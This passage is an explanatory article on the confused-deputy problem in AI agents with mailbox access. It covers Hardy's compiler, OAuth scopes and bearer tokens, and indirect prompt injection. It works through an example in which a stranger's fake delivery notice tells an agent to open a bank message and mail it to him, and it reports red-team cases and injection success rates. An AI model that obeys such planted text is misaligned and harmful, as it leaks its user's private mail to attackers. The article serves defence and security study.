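# The Confused-Deputy Problem in AI Agents with Access to Email and Other Accounts

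## Confused deputies, access tokens and agents

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who should not have that authority. The term comes from operating-system design, where it described an accident with a compiler. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out, often inside a person's own email or other accounts. Such an agent holds credentials that its user deliberately gave it, and it also reads text that strangers wrote. Email is the clearest case because anyone who knows an address can put text in the inbox, and many services send password-reset links and login codes there.

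Suppose a user, Ruth, connects an agent to her mailbox, gives it permission to read her messages, and asks it to summarize the week's mail. How a stranger could exploit this ordinary request is easiest to see in a much older case that didn't involve AI.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a story he called nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The programmers had also added code to the compiler that collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

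SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. The accident took four steps:

1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. The compiler had the licence, so the file opened.
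4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information and destroyed it.

No access check failed. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, reduces the check to whether the compiler can write the billing file, and the correct answer is yes. But the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the permissions of the user who ran it. It needed the licence to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but a request to open a file had no way to specify which applied. Permission that covers whatever a program does, without the program naming which permission it is using or for whom, is called ambient authority.

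Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before SYSX existed, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong later when somebody granted the licence because a different part of the program needed it.

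The programmers tried a better solution, a system call that let a program choose which of its authorities to use before it opened a file. A compiler using the user's authority could not have opened BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held authority over things other than files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen boolean operators.

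Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The idea is older than his paper. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, tentatively traces it to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. In the design Hardy favoured, the compiler holds a capability to STAT and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. A user with no right to write to BILL has no such capability to give, and typing the file's name doesn't help because a name alone no longer opens a file.

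Hardy reported that capability-based systems usually came out smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. That claim deserves some caution, because he gave no measurements and was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based system KeyKOS. The argument about the compiler doesn't depend on it. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, accepts that capabilities rule out the compiler case, where one request leads to one action, but argues that the guarantee lapses once a program stores a capability and later uses it for an unrelated request. This matters for agents because they keep credentials across many tasks.

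### Delegated access through OAuth

The software that runs Ruth's agent usually belongs to a different company from the one that runs her mailbox. She could give that software her password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with doing so. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far broader access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. The OAuth standard instead gives each application a separate credential, called an access token. Permission that a user gives software in this way is called delegated access.

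OAuth has four roles. Ruth is the resource owner. The application that acts for her, here the software around the agent, is the client. An authorisation server, which the mail provider runs, logs her in and issues tokens. The mail service itself, which holds the messages and answers requests that carry a valid token, is the resource server. A typical connection goes as follows:

1. The agent's software sends Ruth's browser to the authorisation server, along with its own identifier, the permissions it wants and an address to return to.
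2. The authorisation server logs Ruth in and shows her a consent screen with the name of the application and the permissions it has requested.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token and, if the provider allows it, a refresh token.
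5. From then on the software attaches the access token to every request for mail, and the mail service checks the token before it answers.

Ruth's password never reaches the agent's software.

The permissions in the first step are expressed as scopes, which are labels on the token that specify the kinds of operation it permits. OAuth defines no scopes itself and each provider writes its own, so the scopes for mail need separate attention. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) gives the example of a read-only scope, which lets a client fetch a user's data but not change it. The authorisation server may grant less than the application requested, and the resource server must reject any request that goes beyond the token's scope.

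The OAuth 2.1 draft, by Hardt and colleagues, would replace the 2012 standard. It combines later security advice into one document and omits features that proved unsafe, including one that let an application collect the user's password and exchange it for a token. The working group aims to submit the draft in December 2026 to the body that approves such standards.

Access tokens are short-lived to limit the harm if one leaks; the one in Hardt's sample response expires after an hour. To replace one, the agent's software presents the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and Ruth needn't be present. Some providers extend the refresh token's life whenever the software uses it. An agent she connected in spring may therefore still be able to read her mail in autumn, unless she or the provider withdraws access.

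In OAuth, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the authorisation server can evaluate its policies when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This is reasonable for Hardt's own example, a printing service that fetches a customer's photos, because the service's fixed code determines what it will request. But an agent's requests depend on what it has just read, and some of that text may not have existed when Ruth gave her consent.

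### Bearer tokens and browser sessions

Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the provider revokes it. Newer techniques tie the token to a key that only the proper client has, and the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends them.

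Those techniques address token theft. A confused-deputy attack doesn't require theft, because the proper client sends the request with the proper token and key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, accordingly lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. Gallo makes the same point about key-bound tokens, noting that the binding establishes who is presenting the token but not whether it should be used for that particular request.

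Some agents do without OAuth and operate a browser in which the user already has a logged-in session. After login, the server typically stores a random identifier in a cookie, which the browser sends back with later requests to the site so that the server can look up whose session it is. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a standard for cookies, classes them as a form of ambient authority and gives "confused deputy" as one name for the resulting problem. Because the web address that designates the resource and the cookie that authorises access come from different places, an attacker who can get the browser to request an address of his choosing also gets the user's authority, much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name and the compiler supplied the licence.

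A session normally identifies only Ruth to the service, while a token belongs to a particular application and has a scope. Ruth can also revoke a token without logging herself out. An agent that works through her logged-in browser can press almost any button she can, and the service cannot reliably distinguish its clicks from hers.

Still, a scoped token removes less ambient authority than it may seem to. Like a capability, it carries a right and should be unforgeable. But a token for reading mail authorises access to every message in the mailbox, and only the request specifies which one to read, so within its scope the token works like the compiler's licence.

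### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes the loop in which an agent works. The host, the software that runs the model, gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches mail and one that opens a message. The model outputs text. If that text is a structured tool call, the host executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a call.

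Agents connect to many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for giving agents access to external tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

When Ruth asks for a summary of the week's mail, the model outputs a call for all messages since Monday. The host attaches her access token and sends the request. The mail service validates the token and returns, say, forty messages, and the host puts their text into the model's input. The model then outputs the summary. In a sensible design, the model never receives the token, since the host can attach it outside the model.

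The agent becomes vulnerable when the forty messages enter the model's input. The model processes Ruth's request and the emails as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model may still follow a command in one of the emails. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of how giving a model retrieved text blurs the line between data and instructions. It introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". In an agent, this means that someone places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them.

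Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly treated the person typing as the attacker. Greshake and colleagues considered an attacker who never touches the system and only plants text where the model will retrieve it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and their own test applications. When a user opened the Bing assistant beside a web page, invisible instructions on the page could steer it. They also noted that an attacker can email the text to someone whose assistant reads the mail, rather than wait for a search to turn it up. They foresaw injected text spreading from one inbox to the next as assistants followed instructions in incoming messages and sent mail in response.

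Those demonstrations used 2023 models, so they don't establish how often a current agent would obey such a message. The attack route is the same, though. In 2026, Surapani and colleagues still described the inbox as both something the agent reads and a source of hostile instructions.

Suppose one of Ruth's forty messages comes from a stranger. It looks like a delivery notice, but below the notice is an instruction for any assistant that reads it to open the latest message from her bank before writing the summary. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs another tool call, and the host attaches the same token as before. The mail service finds that the token is valid and that its scope covers reading, so it returns the bank's message. Each check gives the right answer, as the check at Tymshare did, even though Ruth never asked for that message and the stranger has no right to read it.

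Definitions of "confused deputy" differ in scope. *Delegation Without Trust* applies the term to any agent manipulated by injected content into using its authority for an attacker, while *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where a logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent has. Under either definition, the bank's message is in the model's input but the stranger has not yet received it, and he still needs a way to get it out.

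## How an agent with valid credentials comes to serve the wrong party

Security researchers have used "confused deputy" for two kinds of failure, and a fix for one can leave the other unchanged. In the first, an unauthorised requester asks an agent for data that the agent may fetch but he may not, and the agent gives it to him. In the second, the user has the right to the data, but an instruction injected by a stranger determines how the agent uses that right. Ruth's case is of the second kind, because she is entitled to read the message from her bank. The stranger who wrote the fake delivery notice is not, but he never logged in or asked her agent for anything as a user.

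### Unauthorised requesters

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives an exact condition for an unauthorised requester. Let R be a set of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A logged-in user starts a task, and the agent takes an action that accesses some resource. The agent is a confused deputy if

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Suppose an employee asks a workplace agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no permission to use the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent looks up the salaries, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

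A deputy can have permissions that the requester lacks without being misused. A payment service can move money between banks and a shopper can't, but nothing has gone wrong when the service moves the shopper's money at the shopper's request. Gallo therefore considers whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, as well as whether the requester could have performed it directly. The shopper was entitled to cause the payment, but the Tymshare user was not entitled to cause a write to the billing file.

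Quarkslab, a security company, built a medical assistant called FailMed AI to demonstrate the problem. Patients log in, see their own records and ask a language model about them. The model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, had one tool, which took a patient number and returned the matching record. The testers logged in as John Doe, patient 1, and asked for another patient's history. The model passed that patient's number to the tool, which fetched the record without checking whether it belonged to the logged-in user. This is a confused-deputy problem because the tool had the right to read the record and Doe did not.

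The testers then added a line to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, limiting it to the logged-in patient's records. The model now refused Doe's direct request, but it still fetched patient 2's record when the instruction was in a document that Doe gave it to analyse. Changing the tool to take the user's identity from the login session and refuse any other patient number fixed this. The instruction in the document then failed even under the original, looser prompt. A shorter version of the fix removes the patient number from the tool's inputs, so the model has no influence over whose record comes back.

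Quarkslab treats the missing check as the cause and injection as one way to exploit it. That is correct for this application because Doe has no right to patient 2's record, however the request reaches the tool. Haiku is an old model, and a current one might refuse more often, but the fix doesn't depend on what the model does.

The same fault turns up in working systems. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months in which the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, assessed a range of agents. The most common failure was not controlling who could use the agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network. If Ruth's employer connected her mailbox to such an agent in the office chat, a colleague could ask it what her doctor had written. NVIDIA advises restricting each agent to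 named users and matching its permissions to those of whoever invokes it. A support agent that can reset any customer's password has the same problem on a larger scale, since the general public can send it requests.

### Injected instructions

With Quarkslab's repair applied to Ruth's inbox, the stranger's instruction still succeeds. The mail tool takes her identity from the session, confirms that the mailbox is hers and returns the bank's message. The check passes, as it should, because the pair (Ruth, message) is in R.

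*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* classes this case as indirect prompt injection and defines it by two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. The instruction that led to the action came from a source that has not authenticated.
2. The action does not serve the task that the user set.

Both conditions are necessary because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the oven temperature is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the user wants the assistant to follow it. An email that tells a summarizing agent to send out all the customer data meets both conditions.

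In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page includes a line specifying which of the user's payment cards to use. Buying the ingredients serves the task, but a stranger has chosen how the user pays. The paper's discussion counts this as a violation. Its combined formula, however, exempts any action that serves the task, whatever the source of the instruction, so it would allow the purchase. The inconsistency reflects the difficulty of deciding how much a request authorizes. If Ruth asks her agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the account number will normally come from the invoice itself. Whether her request covers paying into whatever account the email gives depends on what she meant.

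*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, also describes the confusion caused by injected text as uncertainty about what the principal intended, rather than about which principal the deputy serves, as in the traditional case. A list of permissions doesn't record what the principal intended. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* assumes two functions that would supply this information, one that identifies which input caused an action and one that judges whether the action serves the task. They specify what a perfect defence would need to know, and real defences approximate them with heuristics or another model.

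### The dispute over the term

The narrow usage of "confused deputy" requires a requester who lacks the right to do what it requests. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses the term this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for an Australian government department, adopts a version of this usage in which an agent without permissions persuades an agent that has them to act on its behalf. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses the term broadly, for any privileged component that attacker-controlled input induces to misuse its authority. *Silent Egress* also uses it broadly, treating hostile web content as the less-privileged party. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) takes a middle position. It applies the term when a less-privileged component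 causes a more-privileged one to misuse its authority, but describes the forwarding of untrusted content from one agent to another as only "a similar pattern".

Whether Gallo's definition covers this case depends largely on whether the stranger counts as a requester. The definition has four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. If Ruth is the user, the agent's reading of the bank's message fails the first condition, because she already has that privilege. If the stranger is the user and his email is the request, all four conditions hold. Gallo judges an agent's actions against the authority of the person who set the task, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses the authority of the logged-in user. Both standards exclude the stranger.

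The choice of definition affects what a security claim means. If a vendor announces that its agent can no longer become a confused deputy because every tool call now runs with the user's own permissions, that could be true in the narrow sense without making Ruth's mail any safer. The narrow sense is useful because it identifies a fault with a known repair. But a personal mail agent nearly always works for someone who is entitled to the mail, so a definition that considers only the user's rights misses most of what can go wrong. The broad sense fits this case better, as long as nobody assumes that a permission check will fix the problem.

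### Why a model is harder to protect than a compiler

The Tymshare user's file name could change only where the compiler wrote its output, but text in an agent's input can affect which tool the model calls, with what values and in what order. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the tools work. As *Silent Egress* points out, he can describe what he wants in ordinary language, and the model works out the request.

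Databases have a milder version of this problem. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to the database. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the command beforehand and passes the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no place to enforce such a separation. A model predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the tokens before it, and at that level there is no difference between an instruction and a piece of data. Developers can label the data, train the model to prioritise its instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures reduce the risk, but they add a distinction that the underlying system lacks.

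In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, proposed calling a model an "inherently confusable deputy." He argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only make attacks on a model less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a bad use for a language model. His argument is about present models, and nobody has proved that a different architecture couldn't separate instructions from data. The detectors and training that developers now use don't separate them.

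Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's decision is probabilistic. Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time it received the same file name, so one test could reveal the fault and a second could confirm the fix. An agent may ignore the instructions in an email on one run and follow them on the next. One failed attack is therefore little evidence that the agent is safe, and testers have to report how often the attack succeeds over many runs.

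### Where capabilities stop helping

Hardy's capabilities would be enough to stop some attacks on agents. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorizes one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards this request to a second agent, which handles finance, but leaves out the restriction to reading. The finance agent holds a valid credential for payments and makes the payment. The payment service can authenticate the caller but has no way to detect that a line in an email caused the request.

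Gallo's rule for such chains would reject the payment. Write C₀ for the authority in the user's original request and Cᵢ for the authority at step i. Each step may pass on only what it received or less:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, and therefore Cᵢ ⊆ C₀ for every i.

If C₀ contains only the right to read invoices, no later agent can validly pay one, whatever other credentials it has.

But suppose Ruth asks her agent to go through her mail and reply where it can. She has properly granted it two rights, so C₀ = {read mail, send mail}. The stranger's text tells the agent to open the bank's message and send it to him. Both actions are in C₀, neither step needs more authority than the one before it, and the chain leads back to Ruth's request. The stranger supplied the idea of using her two rights together, but no authority. Gallo's claim is consistent with this, since it rules out an injected action only when the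 original request lacked the right to it.

Narrower capabilities would help. If the agent were allowed to reply only to one correspondent, it couldn't send anything to the stranger. But Ruth doesn't specify whom the agent should write to, so somebody or something has to work that out. If the model does so after reading the mail, the stranger's text may influence its choice. Mellafe Zuvic makes this objection to any design in which the model sets its own permissions, since whatever corrupts the tool call can also corrupt the permission.

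*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) summarizes a formal result about ordinary programs by Rajani, Garg and Rezk. Using a small programming language built for proofs, they showed that capability checks do not rule out every confused-deputy attack. An attacker may control a value that the privileged program then writes somewhere sensitive, or a condition that determines which privileged write takes place. Capabilities gave a full guarantee only under extra restrictions on the program and on the initial contents of its memory. A stricter scheme, which tracks everything that influenced a value or a choice, gave the guarantee without those restrictions.

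Ruth's case has both elements, because the stranger supplies a value (his address) and his text also determines whether the agent sends anything. In a conventional program, an analyst can trace which condition led to which write. A model draws on its whole input at once, so a strict tracker would have to treat every output after the delivery notice as possibly influenced by the stranger, and would then block most useful work. Defences based on data flow have to avoid this problem.

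Most agents combine these rights. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, 98 of which had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. This finding does not show that anyone had exploited the combination. The assessors also judged that 38 percent of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond.

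### What agent frameworks check before acting

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a library that runs the agent's loop and passes the model's tool calls to real services. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. The audit examined whether each framework checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy after the model outputs the call, and refuses the call by default if the check fails.

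None of the three did so by default. Each had a "capability gate", a list of the tools that the developer had made available to the model, which is not a capability in Hardy's sense. LangChain looked up the tool by name, generally checked that the inputs had the right format, and ran it. LlamaIndex checked that the tool existed and then passed on the model's values. Stripe's toolkit had a list of allowed actions and worked within the limits of a restricted key, but within those limits it forwarded the amount and the customer that the model supplied. A well-formed account number can pass a format check even if the money shouldn't go to that account.

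To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output in advance, as if an attack had already succeeded. The output was a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code carried out the change on a simulated payment system. The author then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, a control written for the study, which refused it because the account was not on the merchant's verified list. ScopeGate checks, in order:

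- whether the operator's policy covers the tool;
- whether restricted values, such as the account, are on the permitted list;
- whether an amount of money is within the ceiling;
- whether the call carries a trusted identifier that limits accidental or malicious repetition.

It refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error. The operator writes the policy, and no model output may enter it.

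ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, though the same tests had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype. In a further run, a model acting as the attacker had 40 turns and could see the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. It also passed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These are small numbers from one independent researcher testing their own control, and the paper describes them as limited to the cases and the budget used. The audit is firmer evidence because anyone can inspect the same versions of the code, but it covers only defaults. A developer can add the missing check, and Stripe's servers may perform checks that the public toolkit doesn't show.

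Checking values against a list suits payouts because a merchant has few legitimate accounts and knows them in advance. It suits Ruth's email less well because she writes to new people all the time. A list also wouldn't block the call that opens her bank's message, because the call names a message in her own mailbox, which she has allowed the agent to read.

### How often models follow injected instructions

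Companies now publish some of these success rates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from late 2025 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and is useful mainly as a baseline. VentureBeat reports figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which differ enormously between settings. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5 in July.

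| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier |
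| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | below 2.0% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier |

The figures for repeated attempts give the chance that at least one succeeds, which matters for email because a stranger who fails can write again. These figures rise more slowly with each attempt than they would if the attempts were independent. At 3.1 percent per attempt, at least one of fifteen independent attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed about 38 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 20 percent. Attacks probably fail on some test cases however often they are repeated, and succeed early on others. A low rate for single attempts can therefore hide a few tasks on which the model is quite easy to redirect.

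Attack success rates differ as much between models as between settings. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 43.9 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its competitors', which is a reason for caution, although the benchmark came from an outside firm.

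Added safeguards lowered the 78.6 percent for Opus 4.6 to 57.1 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, single attack attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 percent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. In a browser, attackers succeeded about 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

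That is a large improvement, and older claims about how easily injected text misleads agents are out of date for this model. The zero successes came from the model running in Anthropic's own software with the company's added safeguards, which another developer building a mail agent on Opus 5 may not have. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Schneier similarly says that preventing prompt injection in general remains impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

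Many products run on cheaper models, which attempted a forbidden action more often on average than flagship models in a test reported by Mellafe Zuvic. The test covered 27 models, and the injected text presented the action as part of the user's task. The twelve low-cost models attempted it in an average of 60.3 percent of trials, compared with 18.9 percent for the fifteen flagship models. Individual results ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time. These rates count attempts inside a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the source gives no confidence intervals for the two averages. The rates also depended heavily on the wording of the attack. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7 percent of trials with a crude injection and 45.9 percent with the more careful one, so any published rate applies only to the combination of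 model and attack tested.

None of these tests used a personal mail agent on a real inbox. Some of the benchmark attackers could adapt after a failure, but a stranger who writes to Ruth usually can't see why his message failed. The rates for repeated attempts may therefore overstate the danger to any one person. But he can send the same message to many people. If one agent in a thousand followed it, sending it to a million agents would yield a thousand that did, each with whatever access its user had granted.

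## What tokens, scopes and browser sessions allow, and why read-only access is not harmless

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent's credentials permit. Ruth's mail provider decides which scopes exist, the agent's developer decides which to request, and Ruth decides whether to agree to what the consent screen shows her.

### What the mail scopes cover

For Gmail, Google publishes a list of scopes with a short description of each. Microsoft calls its equivalents permissions and defines them for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other companies' software reaches Outlook mail. The main ones correspond roughly:

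| Access | Gmail scope | Microsoft permission | What it allows | Exposes the body of a reset message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic | Seeing headers and other basic properties, such as sender and subject | No |
| Read | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | Reading every message in the mailbox | Yes |
| Send | gmail.send | Mail.Send | Sending mail as the user | No |
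| Modify | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite | Reading and changing mail; Gmail's version includes sending, Microsoft's does not | Yes |
| Full | Gmail's full-access scope | No single Mail permission; ReadWrite and Send together come close | Reading, sending and permanently deleting | Yes |

Neither metadata scope exposes message bodies, so an agent limited to these scopes can't read reset links. It can still read subject lines, where some services put login codes, and the senders' names alone can reveal where Ruth has accounts. But an agent can't write the summary she asked for without reading message bodies, so a useful mail assistant will nearly always need at least the read scope.

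Read access includes security mail. No Gmail scope or Microsoft Mail permission excludes password resets or login codes, or lets Ruth restrict an agent to certain senders or dates. A developer can filter out security mail before it reaches the model, but that filter is part of the developer's own software, and the token still gives access to that mail.

Gmail's add-on scopes come closest to a narrower arrangement. One lets an add-on view messages only while it is running, and another only when the user interacts with it. Both depend on Ruth being present, so they wouldn't suit an agent that sorts her mail overnight. They also limit only when the add-on can read, so they don't protect her if she runs it on a mailbox that already contains the hostile email.

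Scopes with similar names can grant different permissions. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite lets software create, change and delete messages but not send them, while gmail.modify also allows sending. A developer who adapted an Outlook agent for Gmail and picked the scope with the closest name would give the agent a new way to send information out of the mailbox.

Older mail protocols can also force a broad grant. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the full-access scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, which many traditional mail programs use. An agent that uses IMAP only to read mail would still have a token that allows it to send messages and delete them permanently. Google advises developers to request this scope only if their software needs to delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash.

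### Who can grant access, and for how long

Each Microsoft permission in the table has two forms. The delegated form covers the signed-in user's mailbox. The application form works without a signed-in user and covers every mailbox in the organisation, although administrators can restrict it to particular ones. A workplace agent with the unrestricted application form can open any employee's mail, no matter who is asking it a question. If the agent's own software doesn't check the requester's rights, the agent has the fault that NVIDIA's red team found most often.

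Even delegated access can include other people's mail. Mail.Read.Shared covers messages that others have shared with the user, so if Ruth granted it at work, the agent could read a colleague's shared mail without the colleague having approved the agent's access.

According to Microsoft's reference list, the delegated permissions in the table do not require an administrator's consent, but organisations often apply stricter rules. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, an independent blog post, Microsoft's managed default policy has prevented users from approving several of them on their own since November 2025, including Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.ReadBasic. An employee under that policy would need an administrator to approve a mail agent, while someone with a personal account can still approve one alone.

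Microsoft is also narrowing Mail.ReadWrite. From 31 December 2026, software will need a separate permission, granted by an administrator, to change the sensitive properties of a message that is no longer a draft (Microsoft, 2026). This protects the integrity of existing mail but does not affect who can read it.

Google relies more on reviewing the software. It classes most Gmail scopes that expose messages as "restricted", so developers who use them must pass a verification process. Developers who store the data on servers or transmit it must also undergo a security assessment. Most agents would need this assessment because they send mail to a model running elsewhere. Such a review may well catch careless storage, but it can hardly establish how a model will respond to future emails.

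Google puts gmail.send in its "sensitive" class, which is less strict than the class for gmail.metadata. This ranking makes sense for an ordinary application, because software that can only send mail can't reveal what is in the mailbox. But an agent may get private data from somewhere else, such as a folder of documents, and permission to send mail then lets it send that data out. Google rates each scope separately, so its classes don't reflect what an agent could do with several at once.

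Access can also last longer than users expect. To get a refresh token from Microsoft, software requests a permission called offline_access. Microsoft's login library currently requests this permission by default, so a developer may get long-lived access without thinking about it.

If a user becomes suspicious of an agent, withdrawing its access directly is a better first step than changing her password. On a Google account, a password change revokes the tokens of some mail applications but not others. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, even if they access mail. An IMAP session that is already open can also continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

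### What a scope leaves out

A mail service enforces a scope by checking whether it permits the operation in each request. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content. A scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents the task requires, how many times the software may read them, or that access should end when the task does. Ruth asked for a summary of the week's mail, but her token also permits a search through ten years of it.

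The service also has no control over what happens to data after returning it. Once the mail service returns the bank's message, the agent can copy the text into any other tool it has. Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting or altering messages in the mailbox or sending any from it, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with the text elsewhere.

The number of possible leaks therefore grows with the number of connections. An agent that can read from r private sources and write to w outside channels has r × w paths along which data can leak. If it can read mail, calendar entries and files, and can open web pages, post in a chat and edit shared documents, it has 3 × 3 = 9 paths. Connecting one more outside channel adds three. A consent screen lists only the permissions that one provider is about to grant, so Ruth never sees the nine combinations or gets the chance to refuse one.

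Extensions to OAuth can attach more detail to a token, but somebody still has to translate Ruth's request into that detail. Surapani and colleagues call the missing document an authorization envelope, a software-checkable record of the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time period, and how far the agent may delegate. A request such as "summarize and send the report" contains no such record. The model infers the steps, and the services check each one against scopes that somebody chose before the request.

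### Browser agents and logged-in sessions

An agent that works through Ruth's logged-in browser is not limited by scopes. In her webmail, it can read and send messages and change filters and forwarding settings. The site has no read-only mode because it was built for Ruth to use herself.

A browser session can give an agent access to more than one mailbox. If Ruth is logged in to a shop in the browser the agent uses, the agent can also use her shop account, which a Gmail token wouldn't allow. A browser agent can also press "agree" on an OAuth consent screen, so a short visit to a website can produce a token that remains valid after the browser has closed.

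The developer can program the browser agent to refuse certain sites or ask before pressing certain buttons. These rules can help, but they run in the agent's own software, and the mail service doesn't enforce them or have any information about them. Harmless clicks are also hard to define. Opening a link in an email may only display a page, or it may cancel a subscription or confirm an order. Requesting a page also sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an agent that may only "look at" websites can still send them text in the address.

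People accept these risks partly because many sites offer no OAuth interface, but a browser agent works with nearly all of them. MCP servers that a user installs on her own computer carry similar risks. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that these programs run with the same privileges as the software that starts them, which may include access to files that no scope covers.

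### Consent and tokens that pass through an MCP server

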